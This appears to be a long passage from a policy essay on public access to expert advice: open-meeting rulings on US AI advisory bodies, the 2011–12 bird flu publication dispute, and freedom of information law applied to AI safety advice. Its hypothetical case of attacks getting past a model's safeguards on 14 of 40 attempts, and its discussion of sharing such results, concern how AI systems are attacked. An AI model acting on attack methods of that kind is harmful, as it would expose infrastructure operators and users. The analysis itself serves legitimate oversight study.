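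After losing on whether the commission was an agency, the government argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, so the commission didn't have to hold open meetings. McFadden rejected this argument in June 2020 in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He accepted that a body with power to make binding decisions might not count as advisory. But this commission could only review and recommend, which made it an advisory committee under the Act. In the same 2018 law, Congress had also exempted a commission on cyberspace from the Act but had not exempted the AI commission.

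As a fallback, the government argued that the members were permanent part-time federal employees, which would have put the commission outside the Act. McFadden pointed out that they belonged to a temporary body, had other jobs and met as a full commission only every other month. He cited a 1993 appeal ruling on President Clinton's health care task force, in which the judges warned that the Act "would be rather easy to avoid" if an agency could hire private citizens for two days and call them government staff.

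McFadden's account of the government's arguments includes no claim that openness would make the commission's advice worse. The government complained about the burden of following two disclosure laws, but otherwise argued about definitions. This doesn't mean it accepted that openness was harmless, because harm to the advice would have mattered little to a judge deciding what the words of the law meant.

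The ruling required the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. Members could still discuss military secrets in private, because the grounds for closing a meeting continued to apply. McFadden made both rulings, and EPIC settled the case in July 2021, so no higher court decided whether he was right.

The commission had handed over thousands of pages by July 2020, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). They included an early 2019 report on how advisory commissions should work, which made no recommendations about transparency or public participation (EPIC, 2020). On 20 July the commission streamed a meeting to the public for the first time, and its members voted unanimously for a set of recommendations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations*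 (2020).

Openness did no obvious damage to the commission's later work, and the commission delivered its final report in March 2021, as Congress had asked. This is weak evidence that openness did no harm, because nobody has compared what the members said before and after the ruling, and the report may have been blander than it would otherwise have been. The members may have voted unanimously because they agreed, or because they had settled their differences beforehand, perhaps in the working groups, which met every month. Still, the commission functioned under the Act for more than a year, which counts against the prediction that an AI commission with defence secrets couldn't.

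### The board that never had to open its doors

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) avoided this dispute when it set up its own AI board. The board was to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure, meaning essential systems such as power and water. DHS announced in *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) that the Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act because its subject was sensitive. The law that created DHS lets the Secretary do this without asking Congress or a court.

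The board's members included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Boards and Advisory Committees*. Their companies sell AI to the businesses that run critical infrastructure, or make the chips that AI needs, so they had a large stake in any guidance the board produced. Academics and civil society groups also had seats.

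The Act already allows for sensitive subjects like this one. A committee can close the part of a meeting where members describe a weakness in the power grid and open the part where they discuss who should pay to fix it. The full exemption also removed the duties to announce meetings, keep detailed minutes and balance the membership, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use a list of attendees. The exemption may have made it easier to recruit busy chief executives, who would hesitate to speak freely on a public record, but if that was the reason for it, the aim was candour and convenience rather than security.

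The public learned about the first meeting, in May 2024, from Mayorkas. He told a conference that members had described civil rights and civil liberties as "part and parcel of safety", according to GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’*. He may have summarised the discussion accurately, but nobody outside the meeting could check whether the company heads had said this or only the civil rights advocates who sat with them. The British public was likewise unable to check Burnham's account of his calls to AI companies two years later.

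In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, on what AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators should each do to keep AI safe. A water company could use it to decide what to ask of its suppliers. But readers couldn't tell from it which duties a company head had argued against, or whether developers had more responsibilities in an earlier draft.

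The board lasted less than a year. After Trump ordered his advisers to find unnecessary committees, DHS ended it and seven other bodies on 7 March 2025. The department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) gives the same reason for all eight, that ending them was in the department's best interest. It doesn't discuss the AI board's work, and outsiders who wanted to defend or criticise that work had no minutes to consult.

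### Who advises Washington on AI now

Both of those bodies are gone, and the wider system of expert committees has shrunk. Riddle (2026) reports in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* that hundreds of outside experts who advised the federal government on scientific research have lost their positions since Trump returned to office. An open-meeting law can't prevent this, because it only regulates how existing committees operate.

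Congress created a more durable body, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, by law. An agency can't end it with a notice, though officials could leave its seats empty. It must report its findings and recommendations to the President and to several committees of Congress at least once every three years. A committee that reported in early 2023 and again in early 2026 could have met this requirement without discussing most of the models that people now worry about. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump re-established in January 2025, also covers AI, but it is a general science council and doesn't test models.

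Most of the American safety advice described so far falls outside the Act. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation consists of government staff, so it isn't an advisory committee. The National Security Agency's role in the classified testing of models' hacking abilities is also staff work. A chief executive who telephones the President gives advice as an individual. The Act would apply only if the government put outsiders into a formal group and asked for the group's view, which it currently has little reason to do.

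### Does the law push governments towards informal advisers?

Critics of open-meeting rules often say that officials respond by taking advice informally, so the public sees less than before. Some evidence supports this. The government resisted the Act in court for months to keep the AI commission's meetings closed, and Mayorkas used his power of exemption on the day he announced his board.

The courts have also left a large gap in the Act. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney led a task force on energy policy, and campaigners alleged that energy executives had in effect been members. An appeals court ruled in 2005 that the task force was not an advisory committee because only federal officials had a vote or a veto, so executives could attend and argue without bringing the group under the Act. A president could therefore meet cabinet members and the heads of AI companies every month, let everyone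 speak but give only the cabinet members a vote, and the public would have no right to the minutes.

The number of formal committees rose from 825 in fiscal year 2014 to 1,021 in 2023, whereas one would expect it to fall if the Act drove governments away from them. The law requires 58% of these committees and presidential directives require another 3%, but agencies set up or kept about 400 at their own discretion, knowing that they would have to hold open meetings. Officials plainly haven't stopped using committees, though we can't tell from the count whether they took their most delicate questions elsewhere.

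The cuts of 2025 don't fit the claim very well either. The same notice ended both open committees and the exempt AI board, so exemption did not protect the board. The White House wanted fewer advisers and faster decisions, and it narrowed the reactor committee's work without making its letters secret. A law requiring a committee to exist protected advisers much better than privacy did, since the reactor committee survived and the AI board didn't.

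Britain has no such open-meeting law for its scientific committees, but its prime ministers have still consulted personal advisers and the heads of AI companies off the record. Leaders seem to want private advice from people they trust, whatever the rules for committees are. The American Act probably affects how officials arrange some of this advice, such as who gets a vote or whether a subcommittee does the drafting, more than how much private advice they take.

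A fairer test would compare the calendars of one agency's officials before and after a change in the rules. If private meetings with outside experts increased once a committee had to meet in public, and did not increase at similar agencies, the critics would have a good case. The AI commission would have been a suitable subject in 2020, because the ruling changed its duties partway through its work.

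## The US biosecurity board and the bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012

In November 2011 an American advisory board recommended that two scientific journals leave the methods out of two papers on bird flu, because it feared someone would use them to start a pandemic. Four months later, after a closed meeting that included a classified briefing, the board recommended publishing both papers. The case raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the public should see dangerous findings, and whether it should see experts' advice about them.

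### The board and the two papers

After someone mailed lethal anthrax spores to American public figures in 2001, the US government paid for much more research on dangerous germs. In 2005 it convened the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to advise on research that could do harm as well as good. The voting members come from outside government and include scientists, doctors and lawyers. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, runs the board. Neither the government nor journals have to follow the board's advice.

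The bird flu strain H5N1 had killed nearly 60% of people with confirmed infections, but it hardly ever spread from one person to another, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread more easily. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, investigated this. Each produced an altered virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as a stand-in for people. Kawaoka had worked with a milder virus, so the board worried less about his paper.

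On 12 October 2011 eight board members began receiving packages containing the papers, with instructions to destroy them after review, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The whole board then exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November it recommended that the journals, Science and Nature, publish the conclusions and share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board had never recommended withholding anything before, and in 2005 it had supported full publication of two papers on the 1918 Spanish flu virus.

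### Public advice about secret findings

The NIH announced the board's advice on 20 December, and on 31 January 2012 Science published an article by 22 members explaining it. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints both texts. The members wrote that the potential harm was unusually large and exceeded the benefits of full publication. They accepted that scientists normally describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, but thought doing so here would be irresponsible.

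For several months, the public could read the board's advice but not the findings. The advice was enough for flu researchers and foreign health officials to object, without needing the methods, that the board had undervalued the papers' use in spotting a natural pandemic.

Publishing the advice carried some risk, because anyone could then learn that a panel of experts considered the experiments dangerous and repeatable. But Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September, so the board revealed little new information.

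The published reasons understated the disagreement among the board's members. The article in Science stressed that the members were unanimous about limiting the details. Paul Keim, the board's acting chairman, later told senators that everyone had opposed full publication but that the vote for redaction was split. His testimony, in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012), doesn't include the vote count or what the members who voted against redaction wanted instead.

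### Why restricted sharing failed

According to the NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the journals' editors would consider redaction only if researchers who needed the missing details had a way to get them. The government started looking for a way to provide that access but never found one.

In February the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They asked who would decide which laboratories could have the details, how to send them safely, and whether readers in many countries would keep them secret. They concluded that nobody could set up a system for restricted sharing in time. They also thought redaction would hide less than the board hoped, because both teams had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was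 missing. The group preferred full publication, after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the work to the public. Most of those present were academic flu researchers, who had a professional interest in publication, but their practical objections to redaction were sound.

American law made sharing harder still. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* explains that ordinary research is exempt from export controls only if the government hasn't required a security review before publication. If it has, a laboratory might need a licence to show results to a foreign colleague, even one working in the United States. There was also a diplomatic problem, because under a 2011 agreement, countries that supply flu samples expect to share in the benefits of research on them. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1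 had ruined poultry farmers, could reasonably ask why Americans should decide who read the results.

Much of this was a failure to prepare. In 2007 the board had recommended working out how to communicate sensitive research, including by restricted publication, but little had happened since. The government already vets researchers who handle certain dangerous germs, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that this could be a model for vetting readers. The bird flu case shows that a system for restricted sharing is very hard to devise within a few months while two journals wait, but it doesn't show that such a system can't work.

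### Is a redacted paper any safer?

Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first disliked redaction because it might lead to more censorship. He changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the work. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher and fellow member, argued that publishing the methods by mistake would be permanent, while a journal that withheld them could still release them later.

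Thomas Inglesby, a doctor who ran a biosecurity centre, told the senators that seasonal flu can infect a billion people in a year. A virus that spread as widely and killed 60% of those infected would kill 600 million, and one a hundred times less lethal would still kill six million. Inglesby thought the benefits were less immediate, because few countries analysed the genes of bird flu samples quickly enough to use the findings, and officials would cull an infected flock whatever the virus's genes.

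Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH's infectious disease institute, replied that research brings benefits as findings accumulate, and that the NIH would fund very little if it demanded quick benefits. Secrecy can also keep mistakes from being found. Researchers who believed they had found a new botulinum toxin once withheld its genetic sequence for safety, which limited who could work on treatments. When they shared the bacteria, other laboratories got different results, including on how well existing antitoxins worked.

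Even a summary may help someone repeat an experiment. Before these experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals. The finding that it could was the most useful fact for people preparing for a pandemic, but it would also encourage anyone who hoped to cause one. The board wanted to publish that finding and withhold the details. Redaction of this kind mostly delays people trying to work out what is missing, and it would probably have delayed an amateur far longer than a good laboratory.

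### The closed meeting

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. The meeting was closed, as American law allows for sensitive subjects. Members read in silence for two hours while about 60 officials and others looked on, then questioned the researchers, Fouchier reportedly for another two hours. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that nobody could build a system for restricted sharing quickly. In practice, members could now vote only to publish each paper or to suppress it, as Maher also reported in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

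All 18 voting members present supported publishing Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's, subject to some scientific clarifications. Keim and several others said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access, so the 12 votes don't all indicate enthusiasm for full publication.

The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides' reasons. The majority thought the papers did not describe a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. Fouchier had clarified that his virus didn't kill ferrets that caught it through the air. The majority also gave weight to new, unpublished data on how bird flu was evolving in nature, and to the damage that withholding the work might do to international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's virus looked as dangerous as the natural virus it came from and that his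 paper could enable misuse soon. The government accepted the majority's advice on 20 April, and both papers appeared in the following months.

The findings give the votes without names. Osterholm and two colleagues disclosed that they had opposed Fouchier's paper, and Michael Imperiale, a virologist, said he had supported both papers. Keim declined to reveal his vote.

### What the members took on faith

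Outsiders could test much of this reasoning. A flu specialist could judge whether the findings would help health officials spot a dangerous strain, and once the papers were published, anyone with the training could judge who had been right about Fouchier's virus. But the new data on the virus and the intelligence briefing were not public. The Congressional Research Service noted that the board hadn't said how much weight it gave each factor, so readers couldn't tell whether the majority would have made the same decision without the secret evidence.

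Keim gave the senators a partial answer. He said many members came away from the briefing with the impression that full publication would not appreciably raise the risk of misuse, while withholding the papers would probably have bad political consequences. He thought the briefing had "a great effect" on members' decisions. Outsiders could dispute the diplomatic argument, which the written findings had included in general terms, but not the assessment of who might misuse the research.

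The members couldn't really dispute the assessment either. The briefing was at the "secret" level, and the briefers told them that the supporting information had a higher classification. Most members were academics, and Keim said they "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith". A full transcript of the meeting would not have let the public check the intelligence, because the advisers hadn't checked it themselves. But Fauci said he trusted the intelligence agencies to tell the board what it needed to know.

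The board could have shown how much the secret evidence mattered, without revealing it, by voting before and after the briefing and publishing both tallies. The government could also have cleared two or three members to examine the underlying intelligence and tell the others whether it supported the summary. An AI advisory board will need something similar if its advice depends on tests that a government runs in classified settings.

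### Osterholm's letter

On 12 April Osterholm sent a six-page letter about the meeting to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, and shared it with his fellow members. Someone leaked it, and it was online the next day. CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes, summarises the letter in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012).

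Osterholm wrote that officials had designed the agenda "to produce the outcome that occurred", though he didn't allege a sinister motive. The outside experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research and had a stake in the decision. Nobody who tracked bird flu on the front line spoke to the board. He called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete and "useless" he had heard, because it didn't cover careless researchers who might repeat the work in unsafe laboratories.

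*NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (CIDRAP News, 2012) describes Patterson's reply, in which she denied that the NIH had wanted a particular result. She said she had sent members the draft agenda a week before the meeting and found no comments from Osterholm. She also said that officials from the WHO and the US agriculture department had covered the tracking of the virus. Many members had told her that the briefing was thorough, but she wasn't allowed to discuss its details, so the public has only two insiders' conflicting accounts of it.

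Keim agreed that the list of speakers was biased, but he thought experienced scientists could allow for the bias. He valued the letter as private criticism and said the leak had made a constructive discussion harder. That is a real drawback, and a member who saw what happened to Osterholm's letter might say less in the next one. But without the leak, the public might never have learned that a member thought the evidence was one-sided, and the senators would have had less to ask Keim about two weeks later. The official findings recorded the minority's view of the papers but not Osterholm's view of the meeting. If members could have attached signed comments, as the reactor safety committee's members can, he could have chosen which criticisms to make public.

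The board's relationship with the NIH was also awkward, because the NIH had funded the experiments, ran the board and paid for some members' own research. Imperiale admitted that the thought of upsetting a funder had crossed his mind, though he said he voted according to his conscience. Fauci called the idea of revenge "preposterous". Readers can't tell from a published vote what a member was afraid of, but if members' grants were also published, they could at least see who might have worried about upsetting a funder.

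### Viruses and AI models

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, has proposed a similar compromise for tests of whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes that testers usually publish their main findings and general methods. They would share detailed methods only with trusted agencies, researchers and developers, and specific weaknesses in a model only with those who can act on them. The proposal doesn't discuss the bird flu papers, but its first two tiers closely resemble what the board recommended in 2011.

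Restricted sharing should be easier for AI than it was for the bird flu research. The bird flu details might have helped laboratories and health officials worldwide, who worked under different laws. Only Larch, a few other developers and a few government testers need the exact wording that got past Larch's safeguards, and some of them already exchange such results. Water companies are as scattered as health officials, but they need to know only which of their systems are exposed.

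Details of AI weaknesses can also be made public sooner. The forum suggests wider release once the developer has fixed the problem, or after a set period such as 12 months. In its November 2012 report, the NSABB listed four signs that bird flu research might need restricting: it makes a virus substantially more harmful, the harm could come soon, defences are inadequate, and misuse would take little extra knowledge or skill. The attack on Larch's model might show equivalents of all four on Monday, but defences might no longer be inadequate on Friday, when Larch updates its safeguards. The bird flu methods had no such quick fix and would have stayed dangerous until good vaccines were widely available. A downloadable model such as Kimi K3 is more like the virus in this respect, because its developer can't update the copies people have already downloaded.

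The forum notes that some experts want more openness when a test suggests that a model lacks a dangerous ability. When a test finds the ability, the researchers might publish little more than an overall level of risk. The forum's approach is sensible for security, but outsiders could check reassuring results much more thoroughly than alarming ones, and companies would avoid detailed publicity about their most dangerous models. If a government then delayed a model because of an alarming result, outsiders would have to judge the decision mainly from the advisers' published reasons and dissents, as they did with bird flu in January 2012.

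## Freedom of information and what officials write down

Osterholm's letter about the bird flu meeting became public because someone leaked it. Advice can also become public lawfully against its author's wishes. Many countries have freedom of information laws, which let people ask public bodies for records they hold. These laws apply to what civil servants write, which includes much AI safety advice.

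That includes the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until the reorganisation of July 2026, which also divided DSIT's work among other departments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute now lists itself as part of the Cabinet Office, so a request for its advice would go there.

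Freedom of information laws give people a right only to records that exist. Officials who fear publicity can therefore avoid it by writing less down, and people have argued for 20 years about whether they do.

### The British tests

The British Act came into full effect on 1 January 2005, according to the Ministry of Justice. Anyone can make a request without giving a reason, and the department normally has 20 working days to reply. It can refuse if finding the information would cost too much, or if an exemption applies. Three exemptions matter most for AI advice:

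- **Policy formulation (section 35)** covers information that relates to making or developing government policy. Officials don't have to show that releasing it would do harm.
- **Free and frank advice (section 36)** covers information whose release would be likely to inhibit advice or discussion. It applies only where section 35 doesn't, and a minister must first give a reasonable opinion that the harm is likely.
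- **National security (section 24)** covers information that the government needs to withhold to keep the country safe.

All three are subject to a public interest test. The department may withhold the information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release, so it must release the information if the two are equal. The test does not apply to information from the intelligence agencies. This matters for the institute because it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of one of those agencies.

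Someone whose request is refused can complain to the regulator, the Information Commissioner, and then appeal to a tribunal. In some cases ministers can veto an order to release information, as they did in 2009 with Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war.

### A request for the Larch letter

Suppose the head of the institute sends the minister the letter about Larch four weeks before the model's planned release. A week later, a reporter asks the Cabinet Office for the letter, the test results and any notes of the staff meeting. The reply is due a week after the release, and the department can take longer if it needs time to weigh the public interest. So the request can't help anyone press the minister before the release, even if the department eventually hands over everything.

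Now suppose that Larch repairs the weakness and releases the model on time. The department would have to consider each part of the papers separately, and might reach these answers:

| Part of the papers | Main ground for refusal | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to delay | Policy formulation or frank advice | Release, though perhaps only on appeal |
| 14 successes in 40 attempts | Policy formulation, or Larch's commercial interests | Release |
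| Wording of the attacks | National security | Refusal |
| The two doubters' objections | Policy formulation or frank advice | Uncertain, probably without names |

Officials would first have to decide whether the letter is about policy. If the government was still working out how to handle dangerous models in general, section 35 would probably apply. If it was only deciding what to say to one company, officials might need section 36 instead. The minister whose opinion section 36 requires could be the one who ignored the warning, which would be a conflict of interest. The Commissioner can still order release on public interest grounds.

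Timing affects the balance too. Officials can reasonably argue that ministers need room to consider options without a public row about each one, but that argument weakens once the minister has decided. Section 35 also requires departments to give particular weight to releasing the facts behind a decision, which helps the reporter get the figure of 14 in 40 but not the argument in the staff meeting.

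The department's remaining argument might be that the institute will write its next letter less frankly if this one is released. Whether that is true depends on how officials behave.

### American and European law

The fifth exemption in the US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold internal deliberations. The record must predate a decision and be part of the discussion that led to it. Since 2016 agencies have also had to show that they reasonably foresee harm from release. They must still release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the rest. Unlike British officials, American agencies don't have to weigh that harm against the public interest in release.

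The White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models has become a test of this law. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, asked for the framework in August 2026 and sued on 1 September. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that officials were choosing, without any oversight from outside the executive branch, which companies could release products. The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly".

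The group then narrowed its request, and on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The government's list of the records, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), includes the seven-page framework, a draft executive order, and 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before release. The government cited national security for every record except the draft order. It also claimed the commercial secrecy exemption for the emails and letters, and the internal deliberations exemption for the framework and the draft order.

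The exemption for deliberations exists to protect records like the draft order. The framework is a harder case, because the administration had said it was finished, and the exemption doesn't normally cover final policies. But the government also relied on a privilege for presidential communications, which can protect final documents.

In *Opinion & Order*, a ruling in a case about a legal memo on American strikes against boats, Judge Engelmayer (2026) held that officials can lose that privilege by circulating a document beyond the President's inner circle. He ordered the government to show him privately who had received the memo. His ruling doesn't bind other judges, but Protect Democracy could make a similar argument if officials gave the framework to the companies taking part. The group would still have to overcome the national security claim.

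Even a successful request may take too long. The American backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer simple requests.

While a European Union institution is still deciding a matter, it can refuse to release an internal document about it if release would "seriously undermine" its decision-making, unless there is an overriding public interest in release. After the decision, this protection covers only opinions meant for internal use. Institutions can also refuse release to protect public security, with no public interest test. If the EU's Scientific Panel sent the European Commission an alert about Larch, the Commission could probably refuse to release it while considering what to do, and could also cite the confidentiality rules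 in the AI Act.

### What people have learned by asking about AI

British freedom of information requests about AI safety have mostly produced facts about money and people. DSIT gave a figure for its spending on the 2023 summit (*Cost of the AI Safety Summit*, 2024). It also answered part of a request about the guest list and budget for a conference the institute was planning in San Francisco (*Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference*, 2024).

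Another request led DSIT to publish Matt Clifford's declaration of interests, "recognising the wider public interest" in it. People worried about his later job at Anthropic can see what interests he declared while advising the government, but they still can't see what advice he gave.

The Scottish Government came closer to releasing advice. When asked for its correspondence about the summit, it released most of it but withheld some material as free and frank advice (Scottish Government's *Correspondence relating to the UK Government's AI safety summit*).

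One freedom of information request revealed the policy advice that a minister had been getting from ChatGPT. DSIT (2025) confirmed that it held the chatbot histories of four other ministers, including Patrick Vallance, who had chaired SAGE, but refused to release them. In another case, DSIT refused a full export of the technology secretary Peter Kyle's chats because of the cost, but said it could provide a plain text copy of the official ones. So asking a chatbot a basic question may leave a record, open to public request, that asking a personal adviser might not leave.

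No regulator or tribunal appears to have ruled on a request for AI safety advice. The nearest British decisions concern the government's own use of AI. In September 2025 the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, ordered the Department for Work and Pensions to disclose a list of AI tools that the department had said it would publish later (ICO, 2025). SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) describes a tribunal case from the same year about the tax authority's use of chatbots.

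Decisions on national security are a better guide to what would happen to the institute's reports. In November 2025 the regulator let DSIT withhold parts of a report connected with the 2024 general election (ICO's *Decision notice* (2025)). DSIT had at first refused to release any of it, but the complaint led it to release a redacted version during the investigation.

In a tribunal appeal about a Home Office analysis unit, the Commissioner accepted that some report titles could be released but not the reports, because the reports would reveal the unit's capabilities (Open Court Data). If the same reasoning applied to the AI Security Institute, people might learn that it had written a report on Larch's model but not what the report said. A list of titles would still tell outsiders which models the institute had tested.

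DSIT gave all of its answers before the institute moved. The Cabinet Office also ran the clearing house that coordinated difficult requests across government. According to Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, the clearing house became a way of slowing those requests down. Requesting the institute's advice may therefore become harder, though it is too early to tell.

### The search for a chilling effect

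A "chilling effect" can mean that officials give less thorough advice, that ministers discuss it less frankly, or that the written record gets worse. Robert Hazell, who led the main British research on the Freedom of Information Act, separated these meanings in the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information's *Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell* (2015). The written record could get worse even if advice and discussion did not.

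*The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government* (Hazell, Worthy and Glover, 2010) reports the first systematic study of such a law anywhere. From January 2007 to June 2009, the team at University College London interviewed officials (100 interviews, by Hazell's count), surveyed people who had made requests, and analysed press coverage and legal rulings. For each possible effect, the researchers asked whether anything had changed and by how much. They then considered other explanations, because the government faced other pressures at the same time. Parliamentary questions, for example, rose by half in five years, to roughly 63,000 in 2006–07.

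They found that the Act had made government more open and accountable. It had not improved decisions, public understanding, trust or participation, but it hadn't damaged the civil service's neutrality, the Cabinet system or effective government. *The Impact of Freedom of Information on Whitehall*, an article from a study of the same questions, concluded that the Act was "not powerful enough to do much good or much ill" and that leaks did more damage.

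Hazell said that ministers strongly believed in a chilling effect, while officials tended to be more balanced and recognised that any particular piece of advice was unlikely to be requested. He had found no strong evidence that the Act directly caused a chilling effect.

The Commons Justice Committee also had trouble settling the matter when it reviewed the Act in 2012. It received 140 written submissions and heard from 37 witnesses, according to Parallel Parliament's *Freedom of Information Debate* (2013). Tony Blair, whose government had passed the Act, told the committee that the law would eventually lead to "a different way of conducting the business of government" (Press Gazette). Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, predicted that people would find a medium the Act didn't cover: "The cost of mobile phone bills goes up between ministers" (Civil Service World).

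The committee of MPs found very limited evidence of a "chilling effect" but accepted that there might be a problem "at least of perception", according to Local Government Lawyer's *MPs reject wholesale reforms to FOI regime despite "chilling effect" claims*. The review also said that written records might sometimes be less frank than the advice ministers received, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2012). The committee recommended keeping the existing exemptions and the veto.

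The government tried again in 2015 with the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information, which included two former home secretaries. It took evidence from Hazell and the Information Commissioner, Christopher Graham, who said he had "tried to stick to the facts and leave the campaigning to others" (Independent Commission on Freedom of Information, *Oral Evidence Session 20 January 2016 transcript*, 2016). In March 2016 the commission concluded that the Act was generally working well, but recommended clearer protection for Cabinet discussions. The government decided not to change the law.

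### Why the evidence is weak

Researchers can't count notes that officials never wrote. A thin file might mean that an official feared publicity, had too much work, or attended a dull meeting. Hazell pointed to smaller budgets and the arrival of electronic records as other reasons for poor record-keeping.

Interviews don't settle whether the Act discourages officials from recording advice, because the people who know have an interest in the answer. Officials who said they kept advice off the record would be admitting to doing their job badly, and ministers who dislike the Act have a reason to say it does harm. So ministers would be likely to report a chilling effect and officials to deny it whether or not it existed, which is roughly what happened. The interviews are better evidence against a dramatic change across the whole civil service, since 100 people would probably have struggled to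 hide one.

As a less personal measure, Worthy looks at how often departments use the exemptions for policy and frank advice. There has been no sudden increase, which he takes as support for what officials say. But this evidence is ambiguous, because if officials had stopped writing down sensitive advice, departments would have less of it to withhold and might even use the exemptions less.

British researchers have nothing like the Federal Reserve's transcripts, which let economists compare what the same people said before and after they expected others to read it. The National Archives may soon provide a partial substitute, because departments normally transfer their records there after 20 years and files from the Act's first years are now arriving. Historians could compare briefings from 2003 and 2006 on similar subjects and check whether the later ones mention fewer objections or leave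 out the options that ministers rejected.

### Calls, private messages and deleted chats

Stronger evidence of record avoidance has come from public inquiries, which can demand documents and question people under oath. An inquiry into a costly green heating subsidy in Northern Ireland found that people had deliberately kept no records of some meetings to frustrate freedom of information requests. During the pandemic, the Welsh minister Vaughan Gething told colleagues that he was deleting a group's messages because "they can be captured in an FoI". A senior Scottish health official called deleting messages a "pre-bed ritual" just after someone mentioned freedom of information law.

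The examples Worthy collected show that some people in government avoid leaving records because of the law. They don't show how common this is, because they come from inquiries, which investigate scandals and disasters. They also suggest that senior politicians are a bigger problem than ordinary officials, who told researchers they would get into more trouble for having no record than for having one. PoliticsHome likewise reports signs that officials keep better records because of the Act, while several ministers have used private email for government business.

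The move to WhatsApp is weaker evidence that officials fear disclosure than it looks. In 2022 the Information Commissioner reported that ministers and staff at the health department, like much of the rest of government, had used private channels extensively, but found that they had not done so to avoid information requests. Messaging is quick, and during the pandemic many people could not meet in person. Company executives, whom the Act doesn't cover, also started using WhatsApp. If fear of disclosure were the main cause, a large shift would probably have come in 2005, when the Act took effect, rather than when smartphones became common.

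Officials may also avoid writing things down because they fear leaks. An official who worries that a colleague will pass an email to a newspaper has reason to telephone instead, even in a country with no freedom of information law. After the Brexit referendum, O'Donnell suggested that officials were keeping plans in their heads to avoid the Act, but Democratic Audit's *Disruptive or beneficial?* reports that researchers had looked hard for such an effect and found none. Officials would also have had reason to hide the plans from leakers if disclosure could weaken Britain's negotiating position.

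The British Act covers government business wherever people conduct it, so a message on a private phone may still fall under it, but the message is much harder to find. In May 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the European Commission over text messages between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of Pfizer. The Commission had told a New York Times reporter that it didn't have the messages. The court found that it hadn't credibly explained why, but the ruling didn't produce them.

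Test results are probably the part of AI safety advice most likely to still be written down. Testers can't rely on phone calls to keep track of 40 attempts to break into a water system, and Larch needs an exact account to repair its safeguards. It would be much easier to leave the two doubters' objections, or the minister's reason for rejecting the warning, out of the written record. A reporter could then obtain the figure of 14 in 40 but not find out why nobody acted on it.

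## Consultation responses and private submissions on AI policy

A company, charity or university that writes to a minister can normally post the letter on its website the same day, without a freedom of information request. Many do so when a government asks for views on a proposal. Some governments also publish every response they receive, while others publish only a summary. Advice that groups give in private meetings and papers usually stays private unless a reporter uncovers it.

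### Ten thousand responses to one request

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what to put in its AI Action Plan, a statement of the government's priorities for AI. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) limited responses to 15 pages and required each one to state that it was approved for public release and contained no confidential business information. Respondents also had to let the government reuse their text without attribution, so a reader who recognises a company's idea in the final plan can't be sure where officials got it.

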